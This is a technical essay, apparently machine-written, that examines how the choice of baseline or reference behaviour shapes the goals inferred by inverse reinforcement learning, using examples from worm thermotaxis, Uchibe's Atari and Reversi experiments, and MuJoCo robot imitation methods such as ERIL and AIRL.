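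This is a good answer to the objection about turning, because the autocorrelation of a temperature record also fixes the autocorrelation of its rate of change. $dT$ therefore drifts back towards zero in the surrogates about as fast as in the real worms. If that drift alone produced the band, the surrogates would show an equally strong one. In the normally distributed example above, real and surrogate records would be statistically alike, and the test would correctly detect no difference.

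However, the test can also reject indifferent worms, because the surrogates preserve how often each temperature occurs but not how often each rate of change does. Randomising the record tends to make $dT$ roughly normally distributed, whereas a worm that often pauses has more values near zero than a normal distribution would. Its band at $dT = 0$ could then be stronger than the surrogates' even if the worm has no strategy. Schreiber and Schmitz warn of a related case, in which taking first differences of a distorted linear signal leads to rejection although the underlying dynamics are linear. The worms' $dT$ is a smoothed version of such a difference.

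The method also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* states this assumption for the same null hypothesis. Worm movement isn't stationary. Klein, Krivov and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory search during directed navigation in C. elegans and Drosophila larva*, recorded worms for an hour on plates with no gradient. The worms' turning rate fell throughout, by a factor of $e$ about every 13 minutes, and they spread out almost twice as fast in the second 15 minutes as in the first. Shuffling a record therefore mixes the early, winding part of a track with the later, straighter part.

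The test can also miss a goal that is there. For normally distributed data, *Constrained randomization of time series for hypothesis testing* states the null hypothesis that the mean, variance and autocovariance account for all the structure in the series. A worm with a goal can satisfy this hypothesis. If it has a normal baseline of the kind used here and a value function that is quadratic in $T$ and $dT$, its optimal behaviour is a linear process with normal noise. Surrogates would reproduce that behaviour, so the test would have no power to detect the goal. The worm paper likens the fed worms' strategy to proportional-derivative control, which reacts to both an error and its rate of change and is linear in its textbook form.

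The test makes it unlikely that the bands come from autocorrelation and the spread of temperatures alone. But it doesn't rule out other kinds of wandering, so it doesn't establish that a strategy produced the excess.

### Worms without AFD neurons

The worms without AFD neurons provide a more direct check, because they also turn and the researchers tracked and analysed them in the same way. If ordinary turning produced the band at $dT = 0$, their map should also have one, but it shows no dependence on $dT$. This is strong evidence that turning is not the whole explanation, and it fits with AFD's role in sensing temperature change.

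The evidence would be even stronger if killing the neurons changed nothing else. Speed and pauses shape the false band, so a strain that pauses less could lose the band without losing any preference. The smoothing penalty could also flatten a shallow band, particularly in parts of the map the worms rarely visited, and these worms gathered in the cold.

The review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* reports that worms follow lines of constant temperature within 2°C of the temperature they remember, even when starved. This is consistent with the band near 20°C in both fed and starved worms. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the band also extended to other temperatures on their plates, which covered 14 to 26°C. The review gives no reason to expect this behaviour below 18°C or above 22°C, so turning remains a plausible source of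 the outer parts of the band.

The missing $dT$ structure also doesn't prove that worms without AFD ignore temperature change. In *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006) killed the AFD neurons with a laser, put single worms in droplets, and raised and lowered the droplets' temperature by one degree. Above their remembered temperature, normal worms change direction more often while warming than while cooling, which takes them towards the cold. In worms without AFD, this response was weaker but still present, and it no longer depended on whether the droplet was warmer or cooler than the remembered temperature.

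That is nearly the reverse of the conclusion from the maps, which was that worms without AFD rely mainly on the temperature itself rather than its rate of change. One group of worms swam and the other crawled, but the inertia baseline may explain much of the disagreement. This explanation does not come from a published source. In the formula, the noise in $T'$ is independent of the noise in $d'$, so a value function that depends only on $T$ shifts the next temperature without affecting the next rate of change. A worm can't do this, because it can change its temperature only by changing how fast it warms or cools. If a worm reaches the cold by turning more often while warming, a map that slopes evenly towards the cold can show where it went but not how it got there. And a value that falls by the same amount with every degree implies the same push at every temperature, which a worm could produce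 without knowing the temperature.

### Turns that the baseline makes almost impossible

Worms alternate between runs, in which they change direction slightly, and sharp turns. The fit captured only the runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues report no relation between desirability and the rate of sharp turns, which they attribute to runs supplying far more of the data.

The normal baseline adds to the problem. In the example with $\rho = 0.9$, suppose a worm climbing at $d = 1.4S$ turns round within one time step and descends at the same rate. With the best noise width, this is a jump of about six standard deviations, and the baseline makes it about 100 million times less likely than going straight on. The value function can't compensate, because the false value is the same for $1.4S$ and $-1.4S$. A baseline that occasionally let the worm pick a new direction at random would give sharp turns a realistic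 probability. The analyst could then ask whether a worm makes them more often when it is going the wrong way.

Ikeda and colleagues describe worms biasing both how often they turn and how they gradually steer. Klein and colleagues found that worms seeking the cold turned more often when heading towards warmth. The ratio between turning rates in the two directions stayed nearly constant over the hour, even as the worms turned less often overall. This suggests including the falling overall rate in the baseline and the ratio in the goal.

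Even then, temperature and its rate of change may not be enough to define the worm's state. Worms often make several turns in quick succession, and *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) notes that models without internal states don't explain these bouts. If a worm that has just turned is more likely to turn again, two worms with the same $T$ and $dT$ can have different probabilities of turning next, and a baseline defined on those two quantities averages over that difference.

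### Fed against starved

Comparing fed and starved worms avoids much of this trouble because, as with the drivers in Yokohama, an error in a shared baseline cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's values from the other's. Both groups had lived at 20°C and crawled on the same three kinds of plate, yet one group's map has a peak at 20°C and the other's has a dip. The inertia baseline does not refer to 20°C. If warmth makes worms crawl faster, or the plate layout favours certain temperatures, this should affect both groups.

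The comparison assumes that fed and starved worms would move alike if they were indifferent to temperature, but hunger makes this doubtful. Klein and colleagues describe how worms in a new place first search nearby with short runs and then range further with longer ones. Starved worms have already gone without food, so they may begin the hour making longer runs, with fewer turns.

The formula for the false value shows how much that would matter for the band at $dT = 0$. Halving the drift, from $\rho = 0.9$ to $\rho = 0.95$, changes the false value by less than 3%. The false value depends much more on speed, because $S$ is proportional to speed. If starved worms crawled 20% faster, their false preference would be 31% weaker, and some of it would remain in the difference between the maps. The contrast at 20°C is therefore safer than any difference in the strength of the band. Both fits should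 also use the same noise widths, because tuning them separately would give the groups different baselines.

### Recording worms that have nothing to seek

Researchers can also measure much of what the formula assumes by recording worms on plates without a gradient. Ikeda and colleagues used such recordings as a comparison in simulations of thermotaxis, replacing either the turning or the steering with the recorded data to see how much each contributed. *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit* reports that, without a gradient, worms' run length and heading did not evidently change with direction.

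The same recordings could test the inertia baseline, as the bucket did for the turtles, though this proposal does not come from a published source. An analyst would lay an imaginary gradient over the tracks, calculate the $T$ and $dT$ that each worm would have experienced, and run the full analysis on those values. Any band that appeared would be false, because the worms had no temperature difference to respond to. The calculated records could then replace the formula as the baseline dataset in Uchibe's method. Klein and colleagues found that a gradient has little effect on the statistics of worms' random exploration, which supports using a baseline from uniform plates for worms on a gradient. Worms on a uniform plate are still looking for food, so the inferred reward would cover only what temperature adds to that search, which is what a study of thermotaxis needs.

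Later work on animals has mostly changed parts of the method other than the baseline. Schafer and colleagues tried two baselines on guppies, but neither came from fish with nothing to respond to. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the rewards change over time. They identified a small set of objectives that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and tracked how rewards changed as mice learned a labyrinth. A model with switching objectives might suit a worm whose turns come in bouts. Jha and colleagues checked their models by predicting held-out actions and by generating longer stretches of behaviour that resembled the animals' own. As in Yokohama, good predictions don't rule out errors in the baseline and the goal that offset each other.

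## Video games and Reversi with random moves as the baseline

Nobody can write a formula for how a video game would go if the player had no goal, but a computer can press the buttons at random and record what happens. Uchibe used such recordings as the baseline for six Atari games and the board game Reversi. The meaning of the inferred goal then depends on how the data was collected.

### From a ratio to a classifier

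Uchibe and Doya (2014) first developed the method for actions, in *Inverse reinforcement learning using Dynamic Policy Programming*. They estimated the ratio of an expert's action probabilities to those of a baseline policy, then fitted a state cost and a value function to the logarithm of that ratio by least squares. Their patent, *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, applies the method to state transitions, so the analyst no longer needs a record of the actions.

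Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Direct Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Density Ratio Estimation*, merged the two stages. They built the right-hand side of the log-ratio identity into the classifier that separates the expert's transitions from the baseline's. In the notation used so far, the score of a transition is

$$s(x,y) = f(x) + q(x) + \gamma V(y) - V(x),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the starting-state term, $\ln \pi(x)/b(x)$. If the datasets are equally large, the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A transition three times as common in the expert's data has a score of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and a probability of 0.75. Because the score must have this form, training the classifier produces the reward and the value directly. Each function also takes a single state instead of a pair, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

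Uchibe uses a neural network for each of the three functions and trains $f$ first, using a separate classifier trained only on the starting states. Errors at this step are hard to notice. Suppose a board position makes up 3% of the expert's data and 0.1% of the baseline's, so that $f$ should be $\ln 30 = 3.40$, but the first classifier estimates it as 2.40. Like $f$, the reward depends only on $x$, so it can make up the missing 1.00, and the second classifier fits as well as it would with the correct $f$. The position then looks more rewarding only because the expert visited it more often. In later experiments with a robot arm, *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* found the separate state classifier vital when the learner and the expert started from different places.

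### Two jobs for one dataset

The baseline dataset gives the classifier something to compare the expert with and defines what counts as no effort. A dataset can work well for the comparison and still be a poor standard for no effort.

The two datasets need to overlap for the classifier to work. Suppose the expert makes a certain move 90% of the time and the baseline makes it once in a thousand. The log ratio should be 6.8, but a sample of 300 baseline transitions from that state has a 74% chance of not containing the move at all. If the move is missing, only the penalty on large network weights limits the classifier's estimate of the ratio. Using recordings of a slightly weaker expert as the baseline would avoid this problem because they contain nearly all the same moves, but it would count the weaker expert's skill as no effort.

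The patent's first experiment tests the classifier but not the choice of baseline. Uchibe and Doya simulated a pendulum with known costs and drew 300 transitions from the optimal behaviour and 300 from the baseline. Their four ways of estimating the ratio all recovered the costs more accurately than OptV did when it had to estimate the baseline from data, and logistic regression did best. However, they had computed the optimal behaviour using the same baseline they sampled for comparison, so the definition of no effort was guaranteed to be correct.

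If the analyst has neither a formula nor a baseline sample, the patent recommends a uniform distribution over next states. It adds that one can set the density to 1 without loss of generality, because shifting the cost and the value compensates for the constant. The shift does compensate for the constant, but that does not justify treating all next states as equally likely.

The patent also describes an experiment in which seven people, two of them left-handed, tried to swing up a pole and balance it. Five succeeded, and Uchibe and Doya inferred their costs using the same random-policy baseline for all of them. If left-handers tend to swing the pole the other way out of habit, a shared random baseline would make that habit look like a difference in goals. Uchibe and Doya tested whether the inferred costs predicted further trials. One person's costs from the long pole best predicted that person's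 trials with both poles, but a stable habit could produce this result as easily as a stable goal.

Uchibe's slides *確率推論による順・逆強化学習* ("Forward and inverse reinforcement learning by probabilistic inference") include two other kinds of baseline. For a robot that had to reach a green target, the experimenters supplied both the good runs and the baseline runs. For a rat that learned to press the right lever when it heard a tone, the baseline was the same rat's behaviour before training. Comparing the rat with itself largely cancels its old habits and any preferences it already had, such as for one corner of the cage, so the result describes what training added.

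### What random presses remove

In symbols, the random-action baseline is

$$b(y|x) = \sum_a P(y|x,a)\,b(a|x),$$

with every action $a$ equally likely. It removes the game's own physics from the result. Split the next screen $y$ into a part $w$ that the current action can't affect, such as a ball in flight, and a part $u$ that it can, such as the paddle. If the two parts move independently within one step, the probability of $w$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

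$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{b(y|x)} = \frac{\sum_a P(u|x,a)\,\pi(a|x)}{\sum_a P(u|x,a)\,b(a|x)}.$$

The player therefore gets no credit for the ball's flight, whereas the analyst in the drifting boat example credited the boat with motion caused by the current. If the choice of action doesn't affect the next screen, the log ratio is zero.

Comparing a player's moves with random ones captures every difference between them, and not all of those differences reflect a goal. Suppose a game's paddle moves left, moves right or stays still with equal probability under random presses. If someone puts the controller down and walks away with the paddle in the middle, it always stays still. The log ratio for staying still is then $\ln(1/(1/3)) = 1.10$, so the absent player seems to be working to keep the paddle there.

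A person making no effort would more naturally leave the controls alone than press at random, but a baseline in which the paddle never moves puts an infinite penalty on every movement. A compromise is a baseline that does nothing 90% of the time and presses at random otherwise, which keeps the paddle still with probability 0.933 and moves it left with probability 0.033. If a player moves left half the time and stays still the other half, left and still look equally valuable against random presses, but left is worth 3.33 nats more (in units of $\gamma V$) against the mostly idle baseline.

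A random baseline can also make slow reactions look like preferences. Suppose a player with no goal keeps moving left 90% of the time once the paddle is going left, and keeps moving right 80% of the time once it is going right, because the thumb is quicker in one direction. A random player would continue either way half the time. If the player were equally slow in both directions, the slowness would show up only as fitting error, since each direction would have to be worth more than the other. With the uneven rates, a least-squares fit without discounting makes moving left worth 0.41 more than moving right, even though the player has no goal. A baseline built from a human's own reaction times and default presses would remove this error, but it would require recordings of people holding a controller without a goal.

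### One random action from every human screen

Uchibe collected 1.5 million frames of three people playing the Atari games Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and kept the state changes but not the actions. Recordings of a program that pressed buttons at random were not useful, because it lost too early to reach much of what the humans saw later in the game.

Uchibe went back to every state a human had reached, took one random action there, and recorded the next state. Each baseline transition therefore started from the same state as a human transition, so $f$ is zero and Uchibe could drop that network. This prevents the error in the board-position example, where a difference in how often a state appears in the two datasets becomes part of the inferred reward.

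It also leaves the definition of "no effort" unchanged. The identity uses $b(y|x)$ one step at a time, so the baseline only has to specify what a random press would do from each state, not how a whole game would go.

This way of sampling requires the experimenter to return the game to an exact earlier moment and try something else. An emulator can do that by restoring saved memory. A driver in Yokohama or a worm on a plate can't be put back in the same state, and Uchibe concedes that such sampling is not always possible in real applications.

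Every transition in either dataset starts from a state that a human reached, and the score uses the reward only at that starting state. The data therefore don't directly constrain the reward on screens that the humans avoided. A program that learns from this reward will make early mistakes, reach such screens, and depend there on the network's extrapolation.

### Random players at Reversi

In Reversi, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and turning over the opponent's discs, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Uchibe used three programs, one of which moved at random. The other two scored a board by adding the weights of the squares they occupied, subtracting the weights of the squares the opponent occupied, and adding a random number between −2 and 2 to vary the games. A person set the weights for one of these programs, and simulated evolution optimised them for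 the other.

The programs played each other repeatedly, and 100,000 of the winners' transitions became the expert dataset. The baseline was another 100,000 transitions from games between two random players. Random games reach different positions from skilled ones, so this time $f$ was needed, and any error in it could affect the reward.

Collecting complete games of random play doesn't require a way to reset the board, but it randomizes the opponent as well as the player. If a transition runs from one of the player's turns to the next, it includes the opponent's reply. That opponent was always random in the baseline but often skilled in the expert data. Suppose a corner is open and the opponent has ten legal moves. A random opponent takes the corner one time in ten, while a skilled one takes it every time. The log ratio for losing the corner is then $\ln 10 = 2.30$, which the fit attributes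 to the player's goals, as if the player wanted the opponent to have the corner. Randomizing only the player's moves and keeping the original opponent would avoid this.

Keeping only the winners introduces a goal of its own. (The argument comes from no published source.) Imagine that both datasets come from random players, but the "expert" one contains only those who went on to win. Let $W(x)$ be a random player's chance of winning from position $x$. By Bayes' rule, the transition probabilities among winners are

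$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{b(y|x)\,W(y)}{W(x)}.$$

This is exactly the optimal law without discounting, with $V = \ln W$ and zero reward until the game ends. For example, if a random move leads equally often to a position with a winning chance of 0.8 and to one with 0.4, two thirds of the eventual winners will have passed through the better position. The optimal law therefore fits the winners' moves perfectly, so they appear to have been trying to win even though they chose every move at random.

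Uchibe's expert data included the random program's wins, though the paper doesn't report how many. Selecting wins also makes the skilled programs look more intent on winning than their evaluation functions made them. This helps someone who wants a strong Reversi program, but it distorts an account of the three programs' goals.

### Scores and win rates

Uchibe tested the inferred Atari rewards and value functions by measuring how well a new program learned to play with them. The program used DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with either the game's reward or the inferred one, and started either from the inferred value function or from zero. Uchibe did not compare the inferred rewards with the games' own scoring, since IRL does not determine a unique reward.

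| Setting | Atari | Reversi |
|---|---|---|
| Game's reward, inferred value | Best in all six games | Beat all the fixed opponents, but took about 55,000 games to overtake the imitation |
| Inferred reward, inferred value | Lower final scores than with the game's reward, but slightly above the humans in Enduro and Seaquest | Learned fastest and won most |
| Game's reward, no inferred value | Learned more slowly | Lost to learners trained on inferred rewards |
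| Inferred reward, no inferred value | Learned more slowly than with the inferred value | Learned more slowly than with the inferred value |

The imitation in the table is behavioural cloning of the expert data.

These results are useful for training game programs, but they don't establish that the players were pursuing the inferred reward. The best Atari setting didn't use that reward, only the inferred value function as a starting point. Uchibe notes that starting from a value function is essentially equivalent to reward shaping. Any function that roughly ranks screens by how well the game is going could help, even one that contains a baseline error, and training on the game's own reward would correct the error.

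When DQN did use the inferred reward, it maximised that reward without the control cost, so even a perfect estimate would produce behaviour different from the player's. Without that cost, the agent in Todorov's coin example would eliminate heads altogether. Omitting the cost may partly explain why the program outscored the humans at Enduro and Seaquest. Uchibe takes those scores as a sign that the method extracted more useful information from the data.

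In Reversi, the game's reward arrives only at the end, as 1, 0 or −1. Uchibe suggests that the inferred rewards did better because they give information throughout the game. This would explain the faster learning even if the inferred rewards didn't match anyone's goal. The selection of winners is another reason to expect them to favour winning positions.

Uchibe also found no significant difference between programs trained on the inferred reward and programs trained on a reward from a deep version of maximum entropy IRL, which took 38.5 hours of computing, compared with 4.5 for Uchibe's method. The agreement is only a weak independent check on the baseline, because maximum entropy IRL implicitly assumes that all the boards a player can reach with its next move are equally likely. A random player also makes them equally likely, since different legal moves in Reversi always produce different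 boards.

Two of the Reversi programs had known weights for every square, which made a direct test possible. An analyst could infer a value function from one program's games, both wins and losses, and check whether it ranked the boards after that program's moves in the same order as the weights did. Uchibe does not report this test, or a repeat of it with another baseline dataset to measure how much the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

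Removing the comparison data wouldn't settle the matter. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification* (Kishikawa and Arai, 2021) combined Uchibe's method with a classifier that needs no comparison trajectories, and obtained a more expert-like gait in a simulated two-legged walker. But a gait can resemble the expert's even if the inferred reward differs from the expert's, and without a comparison sample it is harder to tell what the method treats as no effort.

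The estimates depend heavily on the baseline dataset, so Uchibe planned to let the learning program generate the baseline transitions as it improved, instead of fixing them in advance.

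## Simulated robots with a changed or a moving reference policy

Uchibe inferred the Atari players' rewards from screens alone, without their button presses. Robot simulators usually also record the motor commands. With these, an analyst can leave the environment out of the comparison and needs to choose only a reference policy, the probabilities with which an agent without a goal would pick each action.

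### What recorded actions remove

A recorded step now consists of a state $x$, an action $a$ and the next state $y$. Let $\pi$ describe the expert, whose goal we want to infer, and $\rho$ the reference agent. The probability of a step is the product of how often the agent is in $x$, how often it picks $a$ there, and how often the environment then produces $y$. Dividing the expert's product by the reference agent's gives

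$$\ln\frac{\pi(x,a,y)}{\rho(x,a,y)} = \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)} + \ln\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\rho(a|x)} + \ln\frac{P(y|x,a)}{P(y|x,a)}.$$

The last term is zero. In the Atari games, the only parts of the screen that cancelled were those the player's current action couldn't affect. Here the effects of the action cancel too, so computing the ratio doesn't require an explicit model of the physics.

The environment returns at the next stage, when the analyst turns the ratio into a reward. If the reward may depend on the action, the optimal law is

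$$\pi(a|x) = \rho(a|x)\,e^{Q(x,a)-V(x)}, \qquad Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\sum_y P(y|x,a)\,V(y).$$

The log ratio gives $Q - V$. The analyst still needs $P$ or a sample of transitions to separate the immediate reward from the future value in $Q$.

A wrong reference policy is also harder to notice than wrong baseline dynamics. If the true reference is $\rho$ and the analyst assumes $\rho'$, the log ratio gains the term $\ln \rho(a|x)/\rho'(a|x)$. A reward that depends on the action can absorb all of it, so the fit is always perfect. In an LMDP, some baseline errors at least showed up as misfit. (This consequence and the next two examples come from no published source.)

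The cancellation fails if the expert and the reference agent face different transition probabilities. Suppose the expert's boat is in a river and the reference boat is on a lake. The last term then includes the effect of the current, so if the expert's boat is only drifting, it again appears to be steering downstream.

The cancellation also fails if the record omits part of the action. If a log contains a car's steering but not its braking, the braking is counted as part of the environment's behavior, which then appears to differ between a careful driver and a random one.

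In *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, Uchibe and Doya point out that a person and a humanoid robot don't move alike. The person would therefore have to demonstrate the task by guiding the robot's limbs by hand, which they consider impractical. They suggest using an additional classifier to estimate the leftover ratio of transition probabilities, but they haven't built one.

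### Swapping the reference policy

Few researchers have changed the reference policy while keeping everything else the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, did so in an appendix. Their method starts from a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in many small steps. In learning to do this, the network learns the slope of $\ln\pi(a|x)$, which tells it how to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. Taking the slope of the optimal law with respect to the action gives

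$$\nabla_a Q(x,a) = \nabla_a \ln \pi(a|x) - \nabla_a \ln \rho(a|x).$$

The method subtracts the reference policy's slope from the expert's and fits $Q$ to the difference. It then estimates $V$ from actions sampled from the reference policy and computes the reward from $Q$ and $V$. A uniform reference policy has a slope of zero.

The appendix compares this uniform reference with a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state. Chen and colleagues took the normal distribution from a newly initialised control network and froze it before inference began, without fitting it to the expert's demonstrations. Both versions used the same demonstrations and training settings. In the three tasks, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, a swimming chain of links, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper have to move forward. The scores are means and standard deviations.

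| Task | Uniform reference | Frozen normal reference | Change in mean | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 284.56 ± 27.64 | 208.42 ± 7.25 | −27% | 315.55 ± 1.38 |
| Walker2d | 4933.41 ± 52.79 | 4722.40 ± 230.42 | −4% | 5861.18 ± 73.99 |
| Hopper | 3413.50 ± 210.23 | 3868.04 ± 79.58 | +13% | 4098.17 ± 247.70 |

The swap lowered the score on Swimmer and raised it on Hopper. On Walker2d it lowered the mean score by less than one standard deviation of the normal-reference scores, so that difference may be due to chance.

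These scores are episodic returns, the total that a program collects under the task's own reward. They measure how well the resulting behaviour performs the task, not how closely the inferred reward matches the true one. On six other tasks, Chen and colleagues compared inferred and true rewards directly and found an average correlation of 0.77. They don't report that comparison for the swap, although MuJoCo tasks also have known rewards.

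The returns may be a poor guide to which reference policy was right. The experts were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives a bonus for random actions. This bonus is a control cost with a uniform reference, so the uniform version made the right assumption, at least approximately, but still scored lower on Hopper.

An invented example shows how the wrong reference could change the score in either direction. Suppose the expert's pushes are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The analyst assumes that an agent without a goal would push around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the reference's slope from the expert's moves the peak of $Q$ to 0.60, so the expert seems to have wanted to push harder than it did and to have held back because pushing was penalized. If a new program then learns from this reward with a uniform reference,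 as ordinary SAC does, it will push harder than the expert, which might help one robot and make another fall over. If the analyst instead assumes a reference standard deviation of 0.15, narrower than the expert's, $Q$ has no peak and the strongest possible push looks best.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method isn't invariant to the reference policy, and that changing the policy changes what the reward means. They also point out that someone has to specify the policy beforehand, because demonstrations don't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without further assumptions. Kohjima and colleagues reached the same conclusion about baseline dynamics.

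### A baseline that moves with the learner

Uchibe and Doya's entropy-regularised imitation learning (ERIL) implements Uchibe's plan to take the baseline from the learning program. As the program improves, its behaviour overlaps more with the expert's, which makes the ratio easier to estimate.

Let $\ell_k$ be the learner's policy in round $k$. Uchibe and Doya assume that the expert's net gain per step is

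$$r_k(x) + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H(\pi) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\ell_k).$$

The term $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|x)\ln\pi(a|x)$ is the entropy of the expert's choices, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The experimenter sets the positive numbers $\kappa$ and $\eta$. The expert is thus rewarded for acting randomly and penalized for departing from the current learner. The penalty is an odd assumption about the expert's motives, since the expert has never encountered the learner, but it makes the learner the point of comparison.

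The optimal law for this problem leads to the ratio equation. With $1/\beta = 1/\kappa + 1/\eta$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\ell_k(a|x)} = r_k(x) - \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \ell_k(a|x) + \gamma\sum_y P(y|x,a)\,V_k(y) - V_k(x).$$

In each round, the learner first acts in the environment and stores its transitions. As in Uchibe's method, one classifier compares states, and a second, built from the ratio equation, compares whole steps and yields $r_k$ and $V_k$. The learner then uses this reward and value function to update its policy and bring its behaviour closer to the expert's. In the next round, the classifiers compare the expert with the improved learner.

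Uchibe and Doya compared ERIL with behavioural cloning and four other imitation methods on six MuJoCo tasks. ERIL needed the fewest simulator interactions on every task. They then removed parts of the method one at a time on a task with a four-legged robot. The version whose second classifier didn't have to follow the ratio equation needed the most data early in training. Removing the first classifier made no significant difference, possibly because the expert and the learner started from similar states.

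These results measure imitation, as the MuJoCo scores in the reference swap did. They are weaker evidence about rewards, partly because the second classifier replaces the sum over next states with the value of the one recorded next state. This matters only if an action can have more than one result. Suppose a step forward lands the robot on firm ground or on ice with equal probability. The ratio of expert to learner is the same for both outcomes, since $P$ cancels, so the classifier will tend to give ground and ice equal values even if the expert much prefers the ground. (This example is not from a published source.) *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lists deterministic transitions among the conditions that adversarial methods, which learn by contrasting the expert with a learner, need to recover a reward.

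### What remains when the learner catches up

Suppose the learner succeeds, so that $\ell_k = \pi$. The left-hand side of the ratio equation becomes zero, leaving

$$r(x) + \gamma\sum_y P(y|x,a)\,V(y) - V(x) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\pi(a|x).$$

The moving baseline has disappeared. What the reward and the value must now explain is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, which differs from a comparison with the uniform policy only by a constant when every state offers the same number of actions. An expert that picks all actions equally often shows no preference among them, and one that favours some actions does. The entropy term therefore fixes the zero point. (Uchibe and Doya derive the ratio equation. The analysis of what happens when the learner catches up, including the numerical examples, comes from no published source.)

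The uniform policy dominates long before that. In the MuJoCo experiments, $\kappa$ was 1 and $\eta$ was 10, so the entropy term had ten times the weight of the penalty for departing from the learner. We can combine the two terms into one control cost whose reference policy is proportional to $\ell_k(a|x)^{1/11}$. If the learner goes left 90% of the time and right otherwise, this reference goes left only 55% of the time.

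Uchibe and Doya show that AIRL, a well-known adversarial method from 2018, is a special case of their equation with $1/\kappa = 1$ and $1/\eta = 0$, so the expert incurs no penalty for departing from the learner. AIRL uses the learner's data for contrast, but its formula corrects for the learner's probability of each action. Uchibe's baseline dataset supplied both the contrast data and the reference policy, whereas in AIRL the learner supplies the contrast data and the reference policy is uniform.

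| Setting | Weight on entropy, $1/\kappa$ | Weight on departure from the learner, $1/\eta$ | What reward and value must explain once the learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 1 | 0 | $\ln\pi(a\|x)$ |
| ERIL on MuJoCo | 1 | 0.1 | $\ln\pi(a\|x)$ |
| ERIL without the entropy term | 0 | Above 0 | Nothing |

In the last row, a reward of zero everywhere fits perfectly once the learner matches the expert, so less of the goal remains to be inferred as the imitation improves. A method that moved only the baseline would therefore arrive at the explanation from the Yokohama proof, that the observed behaviour is itself the baseline.

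Uchibe and Doya used this setting for their recordings of people balancing a pole because the recordings didn't include the forces applied. The reward didn't vanish, and one likely reason is that their algorithm keeps every transition the learner has made. The classifier therefore compares the expert with the average of all past learners, including the unskilled early ones.

This makes the inferred reward depend on how the learner learned. Suppose the expert goes left 90% of the time, and the learner goes left 50% of the time at first, then jumps to 90%. If the learner spends one of ten rounds at 50%, then 86% of the stored moves go left, and the expert appears to prefer left by 0.38 nats. If it spends five rounds at 50%, then 70% of the stored moves go left, and the apparent preference rises to 1.35 nats. The expert's policy and the learner's final policy are the same in both cases.

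The same problem affects comparisons between people. Uchibe and Doya report that the policy inferred from one person's short-pole trials also predicted that person's long-pole trials well, but that this wasn't true for another person. They suggest that the first person, who performed best, used similar reward functions for both poles, while the second used different ones. That may be so, but the learner had a separate policy for each person and each pole, so the comparison data also differed. Their earlier analysis used one random baseline for everyone, which at least kept the comparison data the same.

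### Contrast data from a second network

The one-class classifier that Kishikawa and Arai added to Uchibe's method removes the need for both a learner and comparison recordings. It comes from work on detecting unusual images, where one network adds noise to real samples and tries to reconstruct them, and a second network learns to tell the real samples from the reconstructions, which serve as the contrast data. Kishikawa and Arai report that their method learns rewards and state values quickly, without reinforcement learning.

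The baseline in such a method is whatever the first network produces, which creates two difficulties for inferring a goal. (The arguments below don't come from a published source.) First, the result depends on how good the reconstructions are. If they become perfect, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the expert appears to want nothing. Second, a reconstructed transition may violate the laws of physics. If the network sometimes generates a leg that hangs in mid-air when it should fall, the environment's probabilities don't cancel, and the real walker seems to value letting its leg drop. A learner acting in the simulator can't cause this error, because the simulator produces its transitions.

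Someone who wants a robot that walks like the expert may not mind either problem. For inferring a goal, AIRL has the clearest baseline of these methods, because its answer doesn't depend on how the learner reached it. But AIRL still assumes that an agent without a goal would pick every action equally often, which for a robot with a motor at each joint means moving its joints at random.

### Stating the normalisation

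*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes one such assumption explicit. The method first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of $\ln\pi(a|x)$. By Cao and colleagues' formula, this estimate is itself a reward that explains the behaviour, and shaping it produces all the other rewards that do.

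To select one of them, the analyst states a condition:

$$\sum_a \mu(a|x)\,r(x,a) = g(x).$$

$\mu$ is a chosen set of weights over actions, and $g$ is a chosen number for each state. For example, putting all the weight on "do nothing" and setting $g$ to zero makes doing nothing worth zero in every state. Exactly one reward satisfies the condition. The method finds it by computing the long-run value of following $\mu$, a standard task with many existing algorithms.

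The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a reward. A hypothetical robot moves between two rooms. It stays or leaves with equal probability in room A, and stays 80% of the time in room B. With a discount factor of 0.9, both columns of this table explain its behaviour exactly.

| Action | Reward if staying is worth 0 | Reward if the two actions in each room average 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.10 |
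| Go from A to B | 4.23 | −0.10 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.59 |
| Go from B to A | −5.62 | −0.59 |

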